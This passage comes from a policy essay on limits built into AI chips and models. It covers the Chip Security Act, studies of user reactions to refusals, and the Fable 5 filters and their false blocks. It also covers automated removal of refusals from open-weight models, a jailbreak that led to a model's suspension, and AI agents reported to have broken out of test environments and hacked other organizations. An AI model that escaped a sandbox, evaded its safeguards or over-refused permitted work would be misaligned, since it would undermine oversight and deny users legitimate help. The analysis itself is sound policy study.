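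Errors in a licensing system would do far more harm than errors in a location check, which would require someone to inspect a data center. A licensing error might stop thousands of processors in the middle of a job, perhaps at a hospital or a bank. A foreign government would also have to accept that an American official could shut down its computers by declining to renew a license.

### The Chip Security Act

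When lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, its central requirement was location verification. A draft from that August, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), would have required covered chips to have a mechanism "that permits location verification" before export. Under the later, looser version, the required mechanisms could include on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). The Commerce Department could therefore meet the law's terms without requiring any change to the chips.

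The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a release from the office of the bill's sponsor, Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga. In July, lawmakers added it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, and Beijing called the chip measures a threat to global supply chains, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

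Support grew in November for reasons that had little to do with the technology. Lawmakers and advocates told Reuters that the bills were more likely to pass after news that Huang had had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent (*Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*, 2026). On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include all three measures. Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval they needed.

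As of December 5, 2026, Congress had not passed the defense bill. It has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, but negotiators can still remove sections from this one. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures pass at up to 65%, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

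The other two bills use older methods. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines.

Meanwhile, Nvidia announced its own tracking requirement on November 30. Cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out its processors must use Fleet Intelligence, a tool Nvidia introduced in 2025. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the tool estimates location from server data and signal delays, and customers can use the results in government audits. The tool covers more than 100,000 processors. Nvidia has not said how many it has sold in total, but it sells millions a year, so this is probably a small share. Nvidia also gave no start date for the requirement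 and did not say what would happen to a customer that refused.

### Banknotes or Clipper?

Supporters of on-chip controls can point out that AI processors are unusually easy to regulate. Nvidia designs most of them, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the best ones. A single processor can cost $30,000 or more, so an extra security feature would add little to the price. The main buyers run large data centers, which inspectors can visit. Vermeer concludes that governments have generally found physical goods easier to control than software and knowledge.

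This resembles the case for detecting banknotes in copiers, where central banks had to persuade only a few manufacturers. But that limit was meant to stop amateurs, and governments with their own presses could ignore it. Chip smugglers are professionals, and some may have a government's help. A buyer who expects to use thousands of processors for years can afford to spend a lot to defeat their controls.

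A lack of staff may also weaken inspection. The Congressional Budget Office expects the Chip Security Act to create work for the equivalent of ten full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. Their work would include writing rules, processing license applications and finding unlicensed exporters around the world. Officials enforcing truck speed limits also complained of too few staff, even though trucks were easier to observe because they traveled on public roads.

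In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025), Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, cited the Clipper chip as a lesson in what goes wrong when a government asks for special access. He argued that a built-in kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". The weaknesses left by export-grade encryption support his argument, as does the theft of Nvidia's own certificates.

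His argument is much stronger against licensing than against location checks. A licensing system gives someone outside the data center the power to stop its processors, and an attacker might steal that power. A location check only needs the chip to sign a message. If the check were badly designed, it could introduce a security flaw or reveal where a customer keeps its computers, but it would not expose the customer's data the way Clipper exposed calls.

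The industry's claim that tracking might not work is now much weaker. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account, but its decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes that account easier to believe. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, cites a Bloomberg report that calls the wider overhaul a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls.

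Some evidence supports the worry about lost sales. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible security risks in the H20 chip, and mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying it. No tracking law existed, so the proposal alone gave them a reason, or at least an excuse. China also wants its companies to buy Chinese processors, and might have discouraged the purchases anyway.

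Foreign customers in the 1990s could use free software instead of Clipper, but AI processors have no downloadable substitute. Huawei makes the closest alternatives, but when Beijing began discouraging purchases of Nvidia's H20, Huawei could not match Nvidia's best chips or make enough of its own. Customers in Europe or the Gulf might therefore accept a location check they dislike, at least until a rival offers a comparable chip without one.

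Nvidia's incentives could matter as much as the design. Nvidia wanted the mining limiter to work and controlled every part of it, yet miners defeated it in about fifteen months. A location check that works well would reduce Nvidia's revenue somewhat, because smugglers also pay for their chips. But Nvidia would have to build the check, protect its keys and repair it whenever someone found a way past it.

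## AI refusals: what users choose and how restrictions are removed, 2022 to 2026

Controls on chips affect who can run an AI model, but most people encounter AI restrictions when a chatbot refuses a request. Such refusals became a common experience after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A driver who dislikes a speed limiter can't easily swap cars, but a chatbot user can put the same request to a rival chatbot within seconds, or download a model that someone has altered so that it rarely refuses.

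### What people choose in blind comparisons

Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena type a request, see answers from two unnamed AI models, and pick the better one or declare a tie. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analyzed 49,938 of these comparisons to find out how refusals affect users' choices. Pasch labeled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a program that labeled the rest. The labels distinguish ethical refusals, in which a model declines because a request seems unsafe, illegal or inappropriate, from technical ones, in which it lacks the necessary information or ability, for example because it can't look up today's gold price.

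| Type of answer | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Ethical refusals won 4% of their comparisons with ordinary answers, and technical refusals won 13%. Ethical refusals still did much worse than technical ones after Pasch adjusted for the models involved and the length of their answers. People apparently mind it more when a model refuses on ethical grounds than when it is unable to help. Responses that voiced an ethical concern but attempted the task anyway did better, winning 27% of the time against ordinary answers.

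The penalty was smaller when the request was plainly illegal. Pasch checked the refused requests with an OpenAI moderation tool. Refusals won 15% of the time and lost 34% when the tool flagged the request as illicit, compared with 7% and 55% when it did not flag the request. Unflagged requests made up 70% of the total and included lighthearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games.

The penalty for refusing illicit requests may be smaller because users accept a refusal more readily when they can see the reason for it. But 51% of these comparisons ended in ties, probably because the other model often refused too, so the smaller penalty may partly reflect how often users had no useful answer to choose instead. Pasch's breakdown by topic doesn't separate the cases where both models refused.

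Ethical refusals made up 2.7% of the answers, and each one lowered the chance of winning by about 28 percentage points. Because they were rare, they reduced a model's overall win rate by less than one point on average. They affect a user much more if that user's work often involves sensitive subjects.

### Partial answers

If people mainly dislike getting nothing, a model might annoy them less by giving part of what they asked for. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested this on 480 people, who each judged eight chatbot answers. Before each one, the participant read a motive to imagine. Someone asking for classic jokes, for example, might be compiling a coffee-table book or looking for material to turn into something offensive. The participant then saw one of five kinds of prepared answer:

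- A flat refusal.
- A refusal with a reason.
- A refusal with an offer of related information.
- A partial answer, which gave general information but left out details that someone could act on.
- A full answer.

Participants liked full answers best, even when imagining a harmful motive. Partial answers came second, reducing negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. Ratings depended most on whether the answer matched the participant's expectations, and hardly at all on the imagined motive.

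A developer that trained its model only to please users would therefore produce a model that helped people do harm, because the people harmed don't rate the answers. The same externality makes drivers undervalue speed limiters.

Zheng and colleagues found that nine leading models rarely gave partial answers, though these seem a good compromise. Six reward models, programs that score answers during training, also undervalued them. The partial answers in the study were deliberately vague and did not admit to leaving anything out. Participants saw each kind of refusal only briefly and had no real task that depended on it. In practice, a user who relied on such an answer and later discovered the omission might be angrier than one who had received an honest refusal.

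### Strict models and the market for risky requests

If refusals put users off, a strict developer loses some business to a more permissive one. Kireyev and Vitorino studied this in *User preferences for large language model refusals* (2025), using data from the same website, by then called LMArena. They built a discrete choice model, which uses people's choices to estimate how much they value each feature of a product. In it, a user decides whether to make a safe or a risky request and chooses the AI model with the best answer, allowing for the chance that it will refuse.

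Researchers found that closed models, which only the developer can run or alter, gave better answers and had larger market shares than open ones, but also refused more requests. This let weaker open models compete for the risky requests. If every model had to follow the same refusal policy, open models would lose that advantage, and the market could become more concentrated among the closed firms.

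An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 90% of requests are safe and 10% are risky. The closed model wins 80% of the safe requests because it is better, but only 20% of the risky ones because it often refuses. Its overall share is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20%, or 74%. If a rule makes both models refuse the same requests, the choice between them depends on quality, and the closed model's share rises to about 80%.

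Independent truckers in Canada similarly suspected that large fleets wanted mandatory speed limiters to weaken small competitors. Those fleets had asked for the rule, whereas Kireyev and Vitorino show only that closed AI firms might benefit from a uniform rule, whatever its purpose.

Their estimates leave out price and circumvention. Price is missing because visitors to LMArena pay nothing. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a study of paid use, found open models to be 90% cheaper than closed ones of the same capability, so many customers would have a reason to keep using open models under a uniform rule. Such a rule could change the official version of an open-weight model, but people could still alter their own copies. Some risky requests would probably move to those copies.

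### What business customers want

Visitors to Chatbot Arena judge answers to their own requests. A business often buys AI for other people to use, much as a trucking company buys trucks for employees to drive. A bank would be embarrassed if its customer service chatbot wrote malware or told offensive jokes, so it may want more refusals than the chatbot's users do. Blind comparisons can't measure this demand for refusals, and they also leave out the price, the contract and what happens to the customer's data.

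They also may not reproduce the restrictions that people meet elsewhere. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) found systematic differences between how models moderate content in consumer web apps and in the interfaces that programmers use, even though both supposedly offer the same model.

The best recent evidence on business customers concerns monitoring. In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days to look for misuse that develops over many requests. It promised not to train models on the data, but The Stack reported that the policy still put off some business customers. In September the company offered an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the records in their own cloud storage, where Anthropic's automated systems can still check them. OpenAI had announced a similar policy a month earlier.

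Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the Fortune 100, helped design the safeguards. Wells Fargo said the arrangement gave the bank "exactly what we asked for". These companies accepted monitoring for misuse but objected to handing over their records, some of which fall under confidentiality rules. They were large buyers that chose to take part, and smaller firms may have different priorities.

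### How customers reacted to Claude Fable 5

Anthropic, a leading developer, tightened its restrictions when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It added filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competing model. When a filter detected such a request, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice. This approach is milder than a refusal and more transparent than the vague partial answers in Zheng and colleagues' experiment.

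Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but admitted that the filters would catch harmless requests. It had chosen to block most biology and chemistry so that it could release the model sooner. The 5% includes requests that the company meant to stop, so it is not a false-block rate. It also isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% of harmless requests that an earlier Anthropic filter refused, because a session can contain many requests.

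The burden on some users was also much heavier than the average. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the safeguards cut Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%, which moved it from second place to 94th. Nearly all the lost points must have come from false blocks, because exam questions of this kind are harmless.

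Performance fell less on office-style tasks. On a test called Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself and 17.6% of those that the safeguards diverted to the older model, for a combined rate of 22.0%. These figures imply the safeguards diverted roughly 15% of the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 24.0%, so Fable 5 would have been slightly behind even without the diversions.

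#### Did anyone leave?

Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 within weeks, after a method of getting past its filters prompted US export controls. The model returned on July 1 with an additional filter. Montti (2026) warned in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* that the new filter could block more legitimate requests by mistake.

Grush (2026), in *I used to love Claude*, complained that several Claude models had become preachy and quick to suspect him. One refused to help with a short story in which aliens cast doubt on religious history, but went along when he repeated the prompts in a new conversation. Because AI models vary their answers, a user can sometimes get past a trained refusal by asking again, which doesn't work on a speed limiter. This inconsistency makes the refusal both less effective and more irritating.

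In a poll attached to the article, 36% of 168 readers said Claude had become far too preachy, 14% had seen the problem only once or twice, and 39% had not seen it at all. People with a complaint were probably more likely to open the article and vote. Even Grush was still undecided about switching to Google's Gemini, because he preferred Claude for long conversations.

There are no public figures on how many customers left over the restrictions. Leaving would have been easy, and *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* found frequent turnover among the leading models and developers. The usage limits on Fable 5 in July suggest that demand still exceeded the available computing power, so probably few customers left. But the restrictions arrived together with better performance, and customers may have accepted the restrictions to get it. They might be less willing to accept them in a model that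 was no better than its rivals.

Anthropic kept narrowing the filters, evidently because it thought the complaints mattered. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published in August, reports that a retrained filter reduced biology-related diversions by about 85% in testing. Most questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology could now go to Fable 5, while virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to another model. In November a later version, Fable 5.2, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are as strong as before. If so, many of the earlier blocks added little protection.

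#### Limits that users can't see

Fable 5 also launched with safeguards that would make its help less effective, without telling the user, on requests about building the most advanced AI models. Anthropic estimated that this would affect 0.03% of developers.

In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Ready (2026) objected on behalf of small companies like his travel startup, which trains some of its own AI components. If the model gave him bad advice, he would not know whether the cause was a mistake or a deliberate restriction. He also doubted that anyone could clearly separate advanced AI research from ordinary software work.

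Secrecy can make a limit harder to evade, since a determined user who sees a notice knows to try a different wording. The central banks kept their banknote detector secret for similar reasons, and Photoshop users were angry when they found it. But a designer whose picture of a banknote won't open at least knows that something has blocked it, while a programmer may not know that a hidden limit has made their code subtly worse. Hidden limits can therefore make people distrust answers that were never affected.

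### Tiered access for security and biology

A vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner might ask the same question, so a filter that checks only the question must either refuse the researcher or help the poisoner. Tiered access adds a check on the person asking. DJI similarly let authorized drone pilots unlock restricted zones.

By 2025 Anthropic was exempting some users from its filters after staff checked that their organizations were legitimate, followed Anthropic's rules and kept information secure. In June 2026 it extended the idea to whole models. It gave a small group of security specialists and infrastructure companies access to Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 but without the cybersecurity safeguards, through a program involving the US government. Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists a version with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed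 and the cybersecurity ones still in place.

Anthropic has continued this arrangement. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes one model at two levels of restriction, with the less restricted version available only through programs for trusted users. The separate Life Sciences Verification Program offers professionals more permissive safeguards on several Claude models.

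Vetting can greatly reduce false blocks if most of the legitimate demand comes from a few identifiable organizations. Suppose a filter blocks 1,000 harmless biology requests a day, 800 of them from established laboratories. Exempting those laboratories removes 80% of the false blocks and leaves the filter in place for everyone else. The risk then depends on how often a laboratory employs someone with bad intentions or lets a password leak. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch black markets for leaked login details, among other things.

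The remaining 200 requests may come from students, small startups and independent researchers, who have the most trouble proving they are trustworthy. Large institutions could get better tools than their smaller competitors. Even in August, after the biology filter had improved, Anthropic conceded that the general version of Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. A biologist outside the trusted programs had to use a weaker model or go elsewhere.

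### How many altered models are in circulation

People who want no refusals at all can turn to open-weight models. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face (the main website for sharing AI models) for names and descriptions that suggested someone had removed a model's restrictions. By September 2025 the site held 8,608 such repositories (folders in which people publish models), with at least 43 million downloads in total.

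These numbers give only a rough idea of how many people use altered models. The search terms included "roleplay", so the search may have picked up some models that still refuse dangerous requests, and it would have missed altered models with neutral names. Many repositories contain repackaged copies of the same model, and one person can download a file several times. For comparison, one popular unaltered model had 38 million downloads, and Hugging Face hosted more than 2 million models.

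Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models and 5 unaltered ones. On average, the unaltered models complied fully or partly with 19.2% of the requests, and the altered ones with 80.0%. Smaller altered models sometimes complied as often as much larger ones. Only about 3% of the altered models' responses were errors or nonsense, so the alterations didn't seem to damage the models much. Removing a diesel truck's emission controls can likewise leave it running as well as before, or better.

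The 19.2% figure partly reflects which requests and models were tested, so it does not show that ordinary open models help with a fifth of all dangerous requests. Some of the test requests broke Chinese rules on political content or social stability, and models from elsewhere have less reason to refuse those. One poorly restricted model complied with 39% of the requests, while the other four complied with 18% or less. For requests such as designing a scam message, compliance rose from almost nothing to more than 75%.

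Removal has since become easier, as free software now automates one method that once required an expert. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a 2026 report from NPR, counts more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face altered by that method, up from about 600 in 2024. The figure can't be compared with the 8,608, which covered every method.

An altered model is a class break, like the program that unscrambled DVDs, but distribution is concentrated. Twenty accounts supplied 86% of the downloads Sokhansanj counted, and five supplied 61%. By acting against a few accounts, Hugging Face could make altered models much harder for a casual user to find. It could not recall the copies people already have, and new accounts or other websites could replace the old ones.

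Few companies offer altered models as an online service. Sokhansanj found only one among 529 models on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for AI access. Most users therefore must run these models on their own computers, which puts off some people but also means that nobody monitors how the models are used. More than half the repositories contained files in a format designed for ordinary consumer hardware.

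### Arguments over models that never refuse

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote one of the programs that automate the removal of restrictions, sees AI models as tools for finding information, much like search engines. He told NPR, in the report that Michigan Public republished, that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable and that this creates a stifling intellectual climate. He also worries that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, they will keep their power indefinitely. He is working to keep his software available in case Hugging Face removes altered models.

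Some people who worry about altered models also see uses for them. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, mentions security research and catching criminals. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a counterterrorism center funded by the US government, says police could use them to simulate attacks. But Hunter is alarmed by how cheerfully some altered models encourage a user who proposes violence, and he fears the effect on someone who has nobody else to talk to.

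Evidence of actual harm is mostly anecdotal. A member of a pro-ISIS chat room said he had used an "uncensored" model to research an attack, and users of a crime forum have recommended software for removing refusals to one another. Developers can't see what people ask a model on a private computer, so the lack of better evidence is not very reassuring. It is also unclear whether Weidmann's comparison with search engines holds. If an altered model only repeats what a search would find, removing its refusals changes little. The comparison weakens as models get better at guiding a beginner through a difficult task or doing the task themselves.

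### What a provider can do with a hosted model

A developer that keeps a model on its own computers has advantages over the maker of a car or a DVD player. It can change the limiter for every user at once, read or scan what people ask, and close the accounts of those who break its rules. Fable 5 shows how useful these powers are and how hard it is to get the limiter right beforehand.

Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets past a model's safeguards on a wide range of requests. None found one, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a short trial. Anthropic acknowledged that preventing every such technique was probably impossible and aimed to make them take enough time and resources that it could catch them. The bypass that led to the suspension appeared within weeks.

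The company then withdrew the product, added a filter and restored access on July 1, less than a month after the launch. The film studios could not do the same with DVDs. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the new filter stops the technique in more than 99% of cases. During the withdrawal, customers lost access to the model, including all those who had never tried to misuse it.

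A filter that works 99% of the time is not enough by itself. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The provider therefore also has to notice the failed attempts and ban the user. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Misuse of Its AI* (2026). Outsiders can't easily check such claims or learn how much misuse went unnoticed. Still, the developer of an open-weight model would have had no chance to notice the misuse.

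Monitoring also has drawbacks, as the dispute over 30-day records showed. Chatbot users get less privacy than European drivers with speed assistance, partly because a hosted model has to receive their requests to answer them.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Filters and account bans don't protect an open-weight model, so some developers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of it by removing documents about, say, making biological weapons from its training text. Strictly speaking, this isn't a limiter, because the finished model lacks the ability.

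In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters, some on ordinary text and some on text from which they had filtered material related to biological threats. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of such material. The filtered models resisted this far better than models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training, and they performed about as well as the unfiltered models on unrelated subjects.

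The filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers supplied it along with a question, so a user could get around part of the protection by providing the right documents or connecting the model to a search engine. The models were also small by 2026 standards, and a more capable one might work out some of the missing knowledge from general science.

Filtering training data is probably harder for cybersecurity, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one. Anthropic nevertheless left cybersecurity tasks out when training its hosted model Claude Opus 5, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Opus 5's request filter diverts requests less often than Fable 5's. A model that is worse at hacking needs a less strict filter, so leaving material out of training can also reduce false blocks.

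The main drawback is that the knowledge is missing for everyone. A developer can lift a filter for a vaccine laboratory, but it would have to train the model further to add knowledge the model never acquired. Companies that want to sell to biologists will therefore be reluctant to leave out much biology. Leaving knowledge out is more attractive for an open-weight model, because its developer can't offer tiered access anyway and anyone can remove its refusals.

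### How far open models trail closed ones

How much harm altered models can do depends on how capable the best open-weight models are. The International AI Safety Report, which an international panel of experts wrote for the British government, put them less than a year behind the most advanced closed models, according to Michigan Public. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the gap averaged about three months. In December 2026 it was still a matter of months.

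A refusal on a hosted model is therefore only a temporary barrier. Once a closed model can do something dangerous, an open-weight model will probably be able to do it within a year, and somebody will then remove that model's refusals. Developers can lengthen the delay somewhat by keeping competitors from copying their models' abilities, which is why Fable 5 has a filter for distillation. They can't do much about competitors who make the same advances independently.

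The delay before open models match closed ones is most useful where defenders can act quickly. Security researchers cited in an NPR report republished by Michigan Public say companies that use the strongest closed models to find and repair flaws may keep an advantage over attackers with open ones. Defenders have fewer quick fixes against biological threats. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days, but developing a vaccine and giving it to millions of people usually takes much longer than the current delay.

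## Laws and agreements that require limits on AI, 2023 to 2026

AI developers chose most of their filters and refusals themselves, much as DJI chose geofencing, and could drop them in the same way. Few government rules on AI specify what a model must refuse. Some require a limit in the product, such as a cap on how long a child can chat. More require a process inside the company, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities and reporting the results. A few ban a product or use outright. Since February 2025, for example, the European Union has banned most AI systems that infer employees' emotions at work.

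| Rule | Main demand | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for the most capable models | Process | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Process | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Process | Signed, takes effect January 2027 |
| White House accord | Process | Voluntary, first deadlines December 31 |
| China's generative AI measures | Limit | In force since August 2023 |
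| California's Adam's Law (chatbots and children) | Limit and process | Signed, main duties start July 2027 |
| New York's chatbot law for minors | Limit | Signed, takes effect January 2027 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban | A bill in Congress |

### Safety laws that require testing and reporting

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model normally falls into this group if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must test the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user might. It must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. The act does not list requests that a model must refuse.

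A code of practice from July 2025 comes closer to requiring limiters. Its examples of suitable measures include filtering requests, training a model to refuse, and releasing it to a few users first. Under the code, these measures should withstand attempts to get past them. Signing the code is voluntary, and a developer can show in other ways that it complies with the act. Meta declined to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the law.

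The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, though models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can evaluate a model, order the developer to reduce a risk, or take the model off the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to withdraw a model could work like a mandate, because a developer would have to add whatever limiter satisfied the Commission to keep selling there.

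So far the Commission has only requested information, asking OpenAI and Anthropic in October about AI agents that had broken out of test environments and hacked other organizations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The act exempts research, and some lawyers doubt that it covers such tests, but Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk.

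California's SB 53 relies even more on the companies. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and then follow it. According to Brookings, a Washington research institute, developers must publish the results of their risk assessments before releasing a model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

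Each company writes its own plan, so it can limit its obligations by promising little. It can also weaken the plan later, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law gives the state no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own plan required. OpenAI denied breaking the law and called the plan's wording ambiguous. No fine under SB 53 seems to be public.

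The case for this approach is that nobody yet knows which limits work. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) argues that acting too early could entrench ineffective policies, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. Reports from developers should give lawmakers better evidence for later rules. The 1974 interlock is a fair example of the danger of acting too early, since Congress responded to a badly tested device by banning any interlock requirement, even for a better device.

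California considered a stricter AI safety bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Its author was Scott Wiener, the state senator behind California's speed limiter bill. Critics called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Wiener left the requirement out of SB 53, and *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the new bill too.

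The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law, though it will give developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

California may return to the stricter approach. In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that set standards for independent AI auditors. From 2029, only auditors on a state register will be able to audit compliance with California's AI rules. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws and that a software trade association opposed them because California's standards might conflict with national and international ones.

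In November, Newsom's administration went further and recommended that the state set minimum standards itself (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The proposals would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI, but the legislature would have to pass them first.

### The White House accord

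Federal policy has mostly relied on cooperation. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. On September 29, 2026, Trump published an accord with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, but originally had no deadlines. The White House announced these on December 3, as reported by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

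- By December 31, 2026, each company is to form a team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls.
- By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It should also aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The accord could lead to new limiters, since its "technical safety controls" might include filters or refusals. But the companies set the standards, the commitments are voluntary, and the auditors' work has no deadline. An auditor could find a weak filter and still confirm that the company has met every deadline.

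The German carmakers' speed cap was also a voluntary agreement among a few rivals who had reason to fear regulation. AI companies have a similar reason to cooperate, because Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the accord binding. The six signers do not include Microsoft or Amazon, which also develop AI models, or any Chinese company.

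### China's required refusals

China has the clearest legal requirement that AI refuse certain requests. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 15, 2023, prohibit output that incites subversion or separatism, harms the country's image, or spreads false information, among other things. A company that discovers forbidden output must stop it, correct the model through retraining or other means, and report it to the authorities. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment.

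TC260-003, a technical document from 2024, explains how to test a model for that assessment. The company needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. China is unusual in setting a maximum rate of false blocks. A 5% rate would be very high for ordinary requests, but the second set deliberately includes questions about Chinese politics, history and culture, which a cautious model is most likely to refuse by mistake.

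The Chinese government says the measures protect national security and the public interest. Critics call them censorship, since they make chatbots avoid subjects such as the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. The rules have lasted more than three years, but that is weak evidence that users accept them, because Chinese voters cannot remove the officials responsible, whereas American drivers angry about the interlock could write to Congress.

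China also limits access to substitutes. Regulators can have foreign services blocked for breaking the rules, though some people get around the blocks. But once a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights, people abroad can change its behavior. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided.

Chinese regulators have acted against far more AI products than Western regulators have. In June 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China said that the first stage of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 products and removed over 960,000 pieces of content. The campaign also covered face-swapping apps and unlabeled AI images, so these numbers do not measure how often products answered requests they were required to refuse.

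### Limits on chatbots for minors

American rules on chatbots for minors most closely resemble the car and printer mandates. By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots, which can simulate an ongoing relationship with the user. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) found in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* that all twelve require a notice that the user is talking to AI and a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

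New laws in California and New York go much further. California's Adam's Law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), limits users under 18 to one hour in a single session and two hours a day with a company's companion chatbots. It also turns off push notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, with some exceptions for older teenagers' saved chats. Only a parent can change these settings, and they stay fixed if no parent's account is linked. Volvo's key works similarly, letting a car's owner cap a teenager's speed. A child who reaches the two-hour limit can still switch to another company's chatbot.

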